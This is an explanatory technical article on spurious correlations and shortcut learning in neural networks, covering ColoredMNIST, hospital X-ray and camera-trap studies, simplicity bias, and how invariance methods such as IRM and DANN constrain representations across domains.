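# Spurious correlations, invariant representations and the number of training domains

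## Training domains and spurious correlations

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between an input feature and the label that appears in the training data but changes under other conditions where the model is meant to work. A neural network that relies on such a link can do well on all the data its developers have and still fail in a new place. The standard example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can get nearly all its training pictures right by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

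*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gave the example this form, but it is based on real photographs. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. For a cow on a pasture, the top label was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels concerned water, the shore and the absence of people, and none named an animal. The paper also measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals set off. A classifier trained on images from ten locations in the American Southwest made errors on 19% of other images from those locations and 41% of images from nine new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%. Cropping removes most of the scenery, but the error rate was still more than twice as high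 at new locations, so scenery cannot explain the whole gap. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change from place to place.

### Domains and the aim of training

A domain, which many papers call an environment, is a condition under which someone collects data, such as a hospital, a camera location, a country or a year. Each domain $e$ has its own probability distribution $P^e(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The model trains on data from source domains and has to work on a target domain it has not seen. Whether a dataset has more than one domain depends partly on record-keeping. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shuffled the work of different writers together so that the training and test sets would match. This also discarded information about which properties of a digit hold from one writer to the next.

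It helps to split a predictor in two, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, do. One part, $\Phi$, turns the input into a representation, meaning the features on which the network bases its prediction. The other part, $w$, is the classifier on top, usually the last layer, so that $f = w \circ \Phi$. The risk $R^e(f)$ is the average loss of $f$ in domain $e$. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training examples and minimises

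$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one example. Nothing in this sum records which domain an example came from.

Domain generalisation is the attempt to learn, from source domains alone, a model that works on unseen target domains. Much of the theory states the aim as a low worst-case risk,

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f),$$

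where $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains every domain in which the model is to work and the source domains are only a small part of it. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a distribution other than that of the training set.) Earlier work aimed at a good average over domains instead, and ERM suits that aim well. But, as *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) notes, a good average leaves room for very poor results on large groups of domains. A developer who expects many routine deployments might accept that. One whose model will read X-rays in an unusual hospital probably should not.

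Domain adaptation is easier than domain generalisation because the learner also has data from the target domain, typically inputs without labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how useful these inputs can be. They imagine a pneumonia detector, trained in August, that flags about 0.1% of patients for several months and then 5% in January. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, the clinic can use the detector's known error rates to estimate the true rate of disease from the share of flagged patients, and then correct the detector without new diagnoses. In domain generalisation, the learner has no January X-rays and must rely on an assumption about what the source and target domains have in common. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that every method in the field has to make such an assumption.

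### What makes a feature spurious

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if it is not causal but comes from chance or from a third variable that drives both. Few machine-learning papers use the word this way. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 of them and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The most common idea, in 126 papers, was that a spurious correlation fails to carry over to new data.

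*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* defines that idea precisely. A feature $Z$ is stable (more often called "invariant") if $P(Y \mid Z)$ is the same in every domain, and unstable (more often called "spurious") if it depends on the domain. In Arjovsky and colleagues' version of the cow example, 80% of the cows in one country stand on green pasture and 90% in another. If there are as many camels as cows, and they stand in deserts at matching rates, then a green background means "cow" with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so the background is a spurious feature.

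*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) traces such differences to confounding, where a hidden common cause varies between domains, and to selection, where the rule for including examples varies. Suppose a training set includes only films with at least a hundred reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the rating. In a full catalogue of films, the link weakens or disappears, even though viewers' tastes are the same.

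The definition looks simple, but some cases strain it. Take a symptom that the disease itself produces. Coughing does not cause pneumonia, and a paper that reserves approval for causes of the label would call it spurious. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that this stretches the word, since the disease really does produce the cough, and they avoid the term altogether. The definition by domains puts the matter differently. Let 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 5% of everyone else, in every season, and let $\pi$ be the share of people with pneumonia. Then

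$$P(\text{pneumonia} \mid \text{cough}) = \frac{0.8\,\pi}{0.8\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}.$$

When $\pi$ is 0.1%, a patient with a cough has pneumonia with probability 1.6%. In an epidemic where $\pi$ is 5%, the probability is 46%. The feature is unstable even though the disease shows itself in the same way in both cases. Taken literally, the definition makes every imperfect sign of a disease spurious as soon as prevalence varies, including the shadow on the X-ray, which no doctor would want a model to ignore. Theorists often avoid this by holding the frequency of the labels constant across domains, as Rosenfeld and colleagues do in their model and Veitch and colleagues do in their analysis of domain shift. Under that restriction, the cough is an invariant feature even though it doesn't cause pneumonia.

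A background can also be invariant. Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. Both follow the phase of the moon, so bright nights go with a large tidal range, and a model could predict one from the other quite well even though neither affects the other. A statistician would call the correlation spurious, but it is still useful for forecasting. The same may be true of water behind a bird. In Waterbirds, a well-known test dataset, the background is meant to be irrelevant to whether a bird is a water bird, but in an app for birdwatchers the lake is real evidence. If a lake raises the probability of a water bird by the same amount wherever people use the app, it is invariant under the definition, which gives no reason to remove it. The judgement that backgrounds "shouldn't" matter comes from the developer's idea of the task. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave it to each analyst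 to decide which dependencies are spurious.

The hardest case for invariance as a goal is a correlation that weakens in some domains but never reverses. Suppose that in blurry photographs the animal's shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in every country, while the background agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time, depending on the country. The background is spurious by the definition. Yet a model that reads only the background has a worst-case error of 20%, and a model that reads only the shape has one of 25%, so removing the spurious feature raises the worst-case error. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) make the general point for linear models in *Anchor regression*. If the inputs can shift arbitrarily far, the best worst-case predictor uses the causal coefficients. Real shifts are seldom that large, and for bounded shifts the causal predictor is too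 cautious. Low worst-case risk and invariance are thus separate aims, and they coincide only when the spurious feature does serious harm in some of the domains.

All of these verdicts depend on $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$, because a feature is spurious only relative to a set of domains. Grass may be an entirely reliable sign of a cow across the farms of one county, but it is unreliable if the model has to work in both Ireland and India. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) observe in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that many more pictures in India show cows on city streets. At the other extreme, Bell and Wang note that if the set contained every possible distribution, every correlation would be spurious, because some distribution breaks each of them. They also find that authors rarely say which distributions they have in mind. Arjovsky and colleagues do specify a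 set, which is very wide and includes hypothetical domains, even ones without a Sun. They exclude any change to the average relation between the label and its direct causes, since prediction would then be impossible.

Under this definition, adding domains to the set can turn an invariant feature into a spurious one, but never the reverse. A feature whose relation to the label holds across all the source domains may therefore still be spurious across the larger set of domains that matters.

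### ColoredMNIST

It is hard to tell from photographs which features a network used or how well the best possible model would do. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore built ColoredMNIST, a small artificial problem, to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), their method for finding features whose relation to the label holds in every source domain. They label images of handwritten digits 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, then flip a random quarter of the labels, so even perfect digit recognition predicts the label only 75% of the time. They then colour each digit red or green according to the resulting label, with some exceptions. The domains differ only in the share of exceptions.

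| | Source domain A | Source domain B | Target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour disagrees with label | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Accuracy from shape alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy from colour alone | 90% | 80% | 10% |

In both source domains, the spurious feature, colour, predicts the label better than the invariant feature, shape. When the training data are pooled in equal amounts from each domain, colour indicates the right label 85% of the time and shape 75%. The best guess on the training distribution therefore follows colour whenever the two conflict, and a network that uses both is no more accurate there than one that uses colour alone. Kamath and colleagues calculated the exact result for a version with one bit for shape and one for colour. The ERM solution is wrong 90% of the time in the target domain. Its squared loss there is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the predictor that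 uses shape alone and 0.5 for one that always outputs zero, halfway between the two labels.

Real networks come close to this. The ERM network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained scored 87.4% on the source domains and 17.1% on the target. The first figure is slightly above the 85% achievable from colour alone, which suggests that the network also memorised some training images. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.5% on the source domains and 73.0% on the target.

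Shape alone is the safer choice here largely because the colours reverse in the target domain. If colour agreed with the label at least 60% of the time in every domain, a predictor that gave colour the small weight appropriate to 60% agreement would have a squared loss of 0.364 where agreement was exactly 60% and less where it was higher, slightly better than the 0.375 of shape alone. Even in the actual target domain, someone who knew that the colours had switched could do better than shape alone by reversing the colour rule, which would score 90%. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* therefore argues for adapting spurious features to the target domain instead of discarding them. Without target data, a learner can't adapt them and has to decide beforehand whether to rely on colour.

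Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other, so with enough data a learner can establish that the relation varies. The learner can't tell from these two figures how far the relation may vary elsewhere, and they give no reason to expect agreement of 10%. If colour had agreed with the label 90% of the time in both source domains, it would have looked as stable as shape, and more accurate. Shape has also been tested in only two domains, and a third group of writers might form their digits differently. Arjovsky and colleagues were hopeful, reporting that two domains were often enough in their experiments. Kamath and colleagues hold that it is impossible in general to identify what is invariant across a broad class of domains from a small range of them, and that it becomes possible only when the domains meet certain conditions.

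## Why networks learn shortcuts

ColoredMNIST is designed so that a classifier using only the digit's shape can be at most 75% accurate, but many real tasks have no such limit. A cow's body is enough to tell it from a camel on grass, on sand or in a street, so a network that had learned to classify the animals by their bodies would make no errors in any domain. Even so, ordinary training often produces a network that relies on the landscape.

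*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the training data and on new data from the same distribution, but fails on data from a different one. An overfitted rule, by contrast, already does badly on new data from the same distribution. In the paper's example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every training star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed, so it had learned position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller. An ordinary test set comes from the training distribution, so it can't show whether a network uses position, pixel count or shape.

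There are three main explanations for why networks learn shortcuts. The spurious feature may carry real information about the label that the invariant feature lacks. It may be easier to learn. Or it may fit so many of the examples that memorising the rest is easier than learning the invariant feature.

### When the spurious feature adds information

A chest X-ray is seldom enough to determine whether a patient has pneumonia, so a network can lower its training loss by using anything else in the image that correlates with the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana University's network. Mount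 Sinai's patients were often too ill to leave the ward, and its images were also labelled as pneumonia more liberally.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. AUC is the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-ray, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the new Mount Sinai and NIH images. Another network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was correct for over 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. A metal token that technicians place on the patient was one clue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

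Much of the network's 0.931 score came from telling the hospitals apart. The same network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, about the same as networks trained separately on each hospital. It is less clear that the shortcut hurt performance elsewhere. In Indiana, the jointly trained network scored 0.815, higher than the single-hospital networks' 0.756 and 0.725, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error are wide.

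Zech and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled version of the experiment. They drew training cohorts with equal numbers of patients from Mount Sinai and NIH and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The internal test therefore overstated the network's performance elsewhere by more when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia.

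*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained to be invariant to the direction from which the X-ray was taken. It did better at outside hospitals than a standard classifier. Performance can also fall within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC was 0.76 on its original dataset and 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution, whose collection ran almost a year longer. That drop alone doesn't show that the classifier learned a shortcut, since the patients and the disease could have changed too.

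The camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues probably involves the same mechanism. They picked test locations at random from a set of twenty, trained a classifier on even-day images from other locations, and also tested it on odd-day images from those familiar locations. Even when they counted a burst of frames as correct if the classifier got any one of them right, the error rate was 15% at familiar locations and 29% at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. But each location had its own mix, which makes the background a clue to the species, and darkness, blur and camouflage often hide the animal itself. The researchers also tried an early invariance method, which penalises features that reveal the location, and saw no improvement.

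Ecologists can now start from much stronger models. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a pretrained model that can name over 800,000 species, on 546 camera traps without training it on those sites. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of them but lay between 50% and 80% at another 162. Further training on a site's own images could lower accuracy. On twenty of the cameras, they repeatedly trained the model on all the labelled images so far and tested it on the next period, usually about a month. Average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%, which they attribute to rare species with very few images and to changes in the animals and scenery between periods. A more careful training recipe raised the average to 82.2%. So even one fixed camera produces a series of domains, though the experiment doesn't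 separate the effect of relying on scenery from that of having too few examples.

In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained object detectors on images of buses and trucks, varying the share of white trucks from 75% to 90% to test the effect of colour as a spurious feature. As the share rose, accuracy on trucks increased by 4.2% on test data with the same colour bias, but the detection score for trucks fell by 21% on the original test data.

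### Simple features come first

Networks also rely on features that add no information, so extra information can't be the whole explanation. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph of a vehicle in the bottom half. One class paired zeros with cars and the other paired ones with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the digits between images, the networks' accuracy fell to chance, but shuffling the vehicles had essentially no effect. Yet one of the four architectures, when trained on the vehicles alone, classified 95.4% of them correctly.

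Networks' tendency to rely on simple features is known as simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it fully. A feature is as simple as possible if one threshold separates the classes, and less simple if the classes alternate in bands along its axis, because a classifier then needs several thresholds. In one experiment, the simple feature gave the right label only 95% of the time, while the other features each had seven bands and always gave the right label. Fully connected networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on test data. After the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the banded features and scored 100%.

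Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, observed the order of learning on Waterbirds. They trained a ResNet50, a common image network, and every few passes through the data recorded its response to the bird and the background separately. The response to the background settled much sooner. For an idealised, very wide network, they prove that the spurious feature takes the early lead if

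$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ are the strengths of the spurious and the invariant feature. The background has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird if $\alpha$ is 0.95, but twice as strong if $\alpha$ is 0.75. The paper deliberately does not strictly define "strength", so the condition is better for explaining past results than for predicting results on a new dataset.

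An early lead can become permanent because of the way the usual loss function works. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $f(x)$ be the network's output, and call $m = y f(x)$ the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the influence of an example on the next gradient step is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

At the start of training, $m=0$ and this factor is 0.5. Once the network has learned to associate grass with cows and the margin of a cow on grass has reached 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The picture still shows the cow's body, but the network now learns almost nothing about the body from it. Only pictures of cows in unusual places still have much influence on training, and there are few of them.

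Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation*: one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified setting with a very wide network and two features of unequal strength. They also trained a small network to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the classes, the network used little but the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other optimisers, other architectures and the usual forms of regularisation did not restore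 the curved boundary. They note that starvation is not always harmful, since ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature also holds in the target domain.

Much of this evidence comes from artificial data, because it is hard to rank the features of real photographs by simplicity. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined features rigorously and established the bias for such networks. The claim that spurious features in real data are usually the simple ones is still a hypothesis, and Shah and colleagues present it as one. It is plausible for grass and sand, but less obviously so for the traces a hospital leaves throughout an X-ray.

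### Memorising the exceptions

The networks that relied on a 95% feature in Shah's experiment scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training data, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new data. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain why training can favor this solution. They consider tasks that seem too easy for a shortcut to arise, because the invariant feature determines the label, a straight boundary is enough to use it, and the spurious feature is right only part of the time.

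The simplest case has four kinds of point. The invariant feature is $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and the spurious feature is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. The two features usually agree. Given unlimited time, gradient descent on such data approaches the maximum-margin classifier, the linear boundary with the widest gap between the classes. That classifier ignores the background here, however strong the correlation, because every point is equally far from the boundary that uses only the animal, and tilting it towards the background would not widen the gap.

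Real images differ in that a linear classifier needs larger weights the more of them it has to separate, perhaps because a bigger collection contains more hard cases. Let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the size of the smallest weights that separate the whole training set using invariant features alone, and $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ the size needed for just the exceptions, the cows on sand and camels on grass. The exceptions are few, so $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is much smaller. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew. A classifier can use the background for the majority and small additional weights for the exceptions, and because the maximum-margin solution is the one with the smallest total weights, it does so. If $r = \|w_{\text{min}}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$, the weight on the background satisfies

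$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

For $r = 0.04$, the weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ is at least 0.6. The training examples nearest the boundary have a margin of 1. Reversing the background lowers that margin by $2w_{\text{sp}}$, which is at least 1.2, so the classifier gets them wrong. As $r$ approaches 1, the upper bound forces the weight towards zero.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show the memorisation directly. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always equalled the label. Another agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and the other 298 were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data in which the large input agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the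 noise to fit the hundred or so training examples where the large input disagreed with the label, and it classified only about 30% of new examples of this kind correctly. The model had fewer parameters than training examples, so shortcut learning does not require an overparameterised network.

Networks also learn shortcuts because training stops before the shortcut's influence has faded. In the four-point example, if the background agrees with the label with probability $p$, the first gradient step moves the weight on the background in proportion to $2p-1$, which is 0.8 when $p$ is 0.9, compared with 1 for the weight on the animal. Later steps reduce the background's relative influence, but the gradients have shrunk by then, so it falls only as $1/\ln t$ with training time $t$. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for instance from a thousand steps to a million. Nagarajan and colleagues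 call this a statistical skew.

To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, they made two copies of each image, one with an added spurious feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that did not. They then repeated the agreeing copies to outnumber the others ten to one. Repeating images doesn't change the geometry, yet networks trained on the repeated set relied more on the spurious feature, for both digits and photographs. They also prove that, for linear models on these easy tasks, the shortcut disappears when both skews are absent. They expect other causes as well on harder tasks.

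### When a shortcut leads to failure

A network can use a shortcut and still do well in a new domain. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) studies this in a model small enough to solve exactly. An invariant feature $Z$ agrees with the label with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$ in every domain. A spurious feature $S$ agrees with the label with probability $(1+\rho_e)/2$ in domain $e$. The learner is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, trained on pooled data from several source domains, and $\bar\rho_{\text{train}}$ is the average of $\rho_e$ over those domains.

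If $Z$ is perfect ($\gamma = 1$) and $S$ is not, $S$ receives some weight but always less than $Z$, and the classifier makes no errors in any domain. If $Z$ is noisy, the classifier switches to following $S$ alone once $\bar\rho_{\text{train}} > \gamma$. Its error in a target domain then exceeds that of the rule that follows $Z$ by

$$\frac{\gamma - \rho_{\text{test}}}{2}.$$

Li works through a case with $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\bar\rho_{\text{train}} = 0.80$, so that in training the invariant feature $Z$ is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut $S$ is right 90% of the time. The learner switches to the shortcut. In a target domain with $\rho_{\text{test}} = -0.30$, the shortcut is right only 35% of the time. In one with $\rho_{\text{test}} = 0.70$, it is right 85% of the time and beats the invariant feature. The classifier is the same in both domains, so predicting failure requires knowing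 $\rho_{\text{test}}$, which the training data do not contain, as well as whether the learner has switched.

More examples from the same source domains don't help. According to the paper's formula, a learner that picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer training errors has at least a 99% chance of picking the shortcut in this case with 600 examples. Spreading the source domains further apart doesn't help either if their average stays the same, because the pooled loss depends only on that average. Two source domains with $\rho_e$ of 0.95 and 0.65 lead to the same classifier as two with 0.80, although only the first pair shows that the relation varies.

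The model covers only shortcuts that add information. Its two features are equally simple and equal in scale, and it has no noise inputs for memorising exceptions, so it always relies on a perfect invariant feature when there is one. In the experiments of Shah and Puli, networks favour the shortcut even over a perfect feature. A real network may therefore adopt a shortcut well before $\bar\rho_{\text{train}}$ exceeds $\gamma$.

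### Whether the data or the network is at fault

One could object that shortcuts are a fault of the data, not the network, and that the remedy is to collect better data. If every star in the training images appears in one of two corners, position identifies stars as well as shape does. Geirhos and colleagues say that no network could infer from such images which rule its designers intended, and that even very large datasets usually allow many shortcuts.

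Simplicity bias can produce shortcuts even when the data are unambiguous. In Shah's experiment with the 95% feature, the banded features were right every time and the simple one was not. The networks could learn the banded features, and did so once the simple one was removed, so the fault lay in the training procedure. Other work shows that changing the procedure alone can change the result. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs and obtained the curved boundary from the same shifted points. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their linear problem, a classifier with the same margin on every training example must ignore both the shortcut and the noise. Loss functions that push the margins towards equality also reduced shortcut learning on image and language tasks. Even in the stars and moons example, the shortcut depends on the learner,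 since a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have used position as a shortcut.

Puli's guarantee requires an invariant feature that determines the label, and neither ColoredMNIST nor a chest X-ray has one. If knowing the hospital improves predictions of pneumonia, a procedure that perfectly minimised the pooled loss would use the hospital. To avoid that, the learner needs information that the pooled loss leaves out, such as a record of which hospital each image came from.

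## What invariance methods hold constant across domains

Invariance methods use each training example's domain label to require that some quantity be the same in every source domain. They look for the most accurate predictor that meets this requirement. The quantity may be the distribution of the representation, its distribution within each class, the best prediction given the representation, or the loss. Each requirement excludes different features, and on one small regression problem, two of them select the spurious feature.

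### A regression with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues use a problem with three variables. The task is to predict $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1).$$

$N(0,\sigma^2)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The two source domains have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. In a target domain, the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ may change in any way, but $Y$ is still $X_1$ plus noise of limited variance. $X_2$ is like a gauge that measures $Y$ almost exactly in both source domains but may be broken elsewhere.

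The least-squares weights depend on which variables the regression includes:

| Variables in the regression | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 1 | 1 |
| Effect only | 20/21 | 40/41 |
| Cause and effect | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 |

Only the regression on the cause alone keeps the same weight across domains. It predicts much worse in the source domains, with a mean squared error of 10 in one and 20 in the other, while the regression on both variables has an error below 1 in each. ERM on equal amounts of data from the two domains gives the cause a weight of 1/16 and the effect 15/16. If the gauge is stuck at a million in some target domain, the ERM predictor's squared error is close to a trillion, while the mean squared error of the regression on the cause alone is still the variance of the noise in $Y$.

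The next table shows the result, here and on ColoredMNIST, of enforcing each requirement exactly and then choosing the predictor with the lowest loss. For the regression, the table covers only linear predictors.

| Constant across source domains | Methods | Choice on ColoredMNIST | Choice in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of the representation, $P^e(\Phi(X))$ | DANN, CORAL, MMD | colour | neither variable |
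| Distribution within each class, $P^e(\Phi(X) \mid Y)$ | C-DANN | shape | effect |
| Best prediction, $\mathbb{E}^e[Y \mid \Phi(X)]$ | IRM | shape | cause |
| Loss, $R^e(f)$ | V-REx | shape | effect |

### The distribution of the representation

The idea of matching distributions comes from domain adaptation, with one labelled and one unlabelled domain. A classic bound says that the error in the unlabelled domain is at most the sum of three terms (plus a correction for sample size): the error in the labelled domain, a distance between the two distributions of the representation, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, set out to reduce the first two terms together. Their method, DANN, adds a second classifier $d$ that predicts the domain from the representation. If even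 a good domain classifier does no better than chance, the distributions are close. For several labelled source domains, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{d}\;\sum_{e}\Big(R^e(w\circ\Phi)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}^e\big[\ell_d\big(d(\Phi(X)),\,e\big)\big]\Big),$$

where $\ell_d$ is the loss of the domain classifier and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the matching. One training step goes as follows.

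1. Take a few examples from each domain and compute their representations.
2. Predict the label and the domain of each example, and compute the label loss $L_y$ and the domain loss $L_d$.
3. Change the label classifier to reduce $L_y$, and the domain classifier to reduce $L_d$.
4. Change the parameters $\theta$ of the representation to reduce $L_y$ but increase $L_d$, with step size $\mu$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta}\right).$$

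Only the minus sign inside the brackets differs from ordinary training. Ganin and colleagues implement it by placing a "gradient reversal layer" between the representation and the domain classifier. The layer passes its input on unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. They tested DANN on a toy problem in which the network had to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and the unlabelled domain was a copy of the data rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified part of the rotated copy, while DANN classified every point in both domains correctly.

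Other methods measure the distance directly, without a second classifier. CORAL, which *Deep CORAL* (2016) applies to neural networks, compares covariance matrices. With $d$ features in the representation and covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ in two domains, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_1 - C_2\rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between their entries, divided by $4d^2$. The learner adds it to the classification loss with a weight $\lambda$. The method is simple and still in use: *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) applies it to classifiers that identify radioactive isotopes. Two distributions can have the same covariances and still differ, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges. MMD, short for maximum mean discrepancy, can detect more kinds of difference.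 It maps each representation into a much larger space through a function $\psi$ and compares the averages there:

$$\big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}^1[\psi(\Phi(X))] - \mathbb{E}^2[\psi(\Phi(X))] \,\big\rVert^2.$$

None of these penalties uses the labels, so they cannot detect a change in the relation between a feature and the label. In ColoredMNIST, about half the digits are red in each source domain, so a representation that contains only colour has the same distribution in both and incurs no penalty. Colour also predicts the label better than shape does in these domains.

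In the regression, matching excludes the right feature. The cause has variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so its distribution differs. No linear combination does any better, because the variance of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$\sigma^2\big((a+b)^2 + b^2\big) + b^2,$$

which is the same for both values of $\sigma^2$ only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero. Some nonlinear features do pass, but they needn't be invariant. The sign of $X_1$ is positive half the time in both domains, yet when it is positive, $Y$ averages about 2.5 in one domain and 3.6 in the other.

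Domains with different label frequencies cause another problem. If the representation has the same distribution in two domains, any classifier that uses it must predict each label equally often in both. In the X-ray data of Zech and colleagues, the share of images labelled as pneumonia was 33 percentage points higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH. A classifier that flags the same share of images at both hospitals must have error rates that add up to at least that much. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general result of this kind. Let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the error rates in the two domains, and let $d_Y$ and $d_\Phi$ be the distances between the label distributions and between the representation distributions, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not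 overlap. (The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance.) If $d_Y \ge d_\Phi$, then

$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(d_Y - d_\Phi)^2.$$

For the two hospitals and a perfectly matched representation, this gives about 8 percentage points, much less than the direct count. However, it also covers imperfect matching, and the minimum error rises as the match gets closer. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

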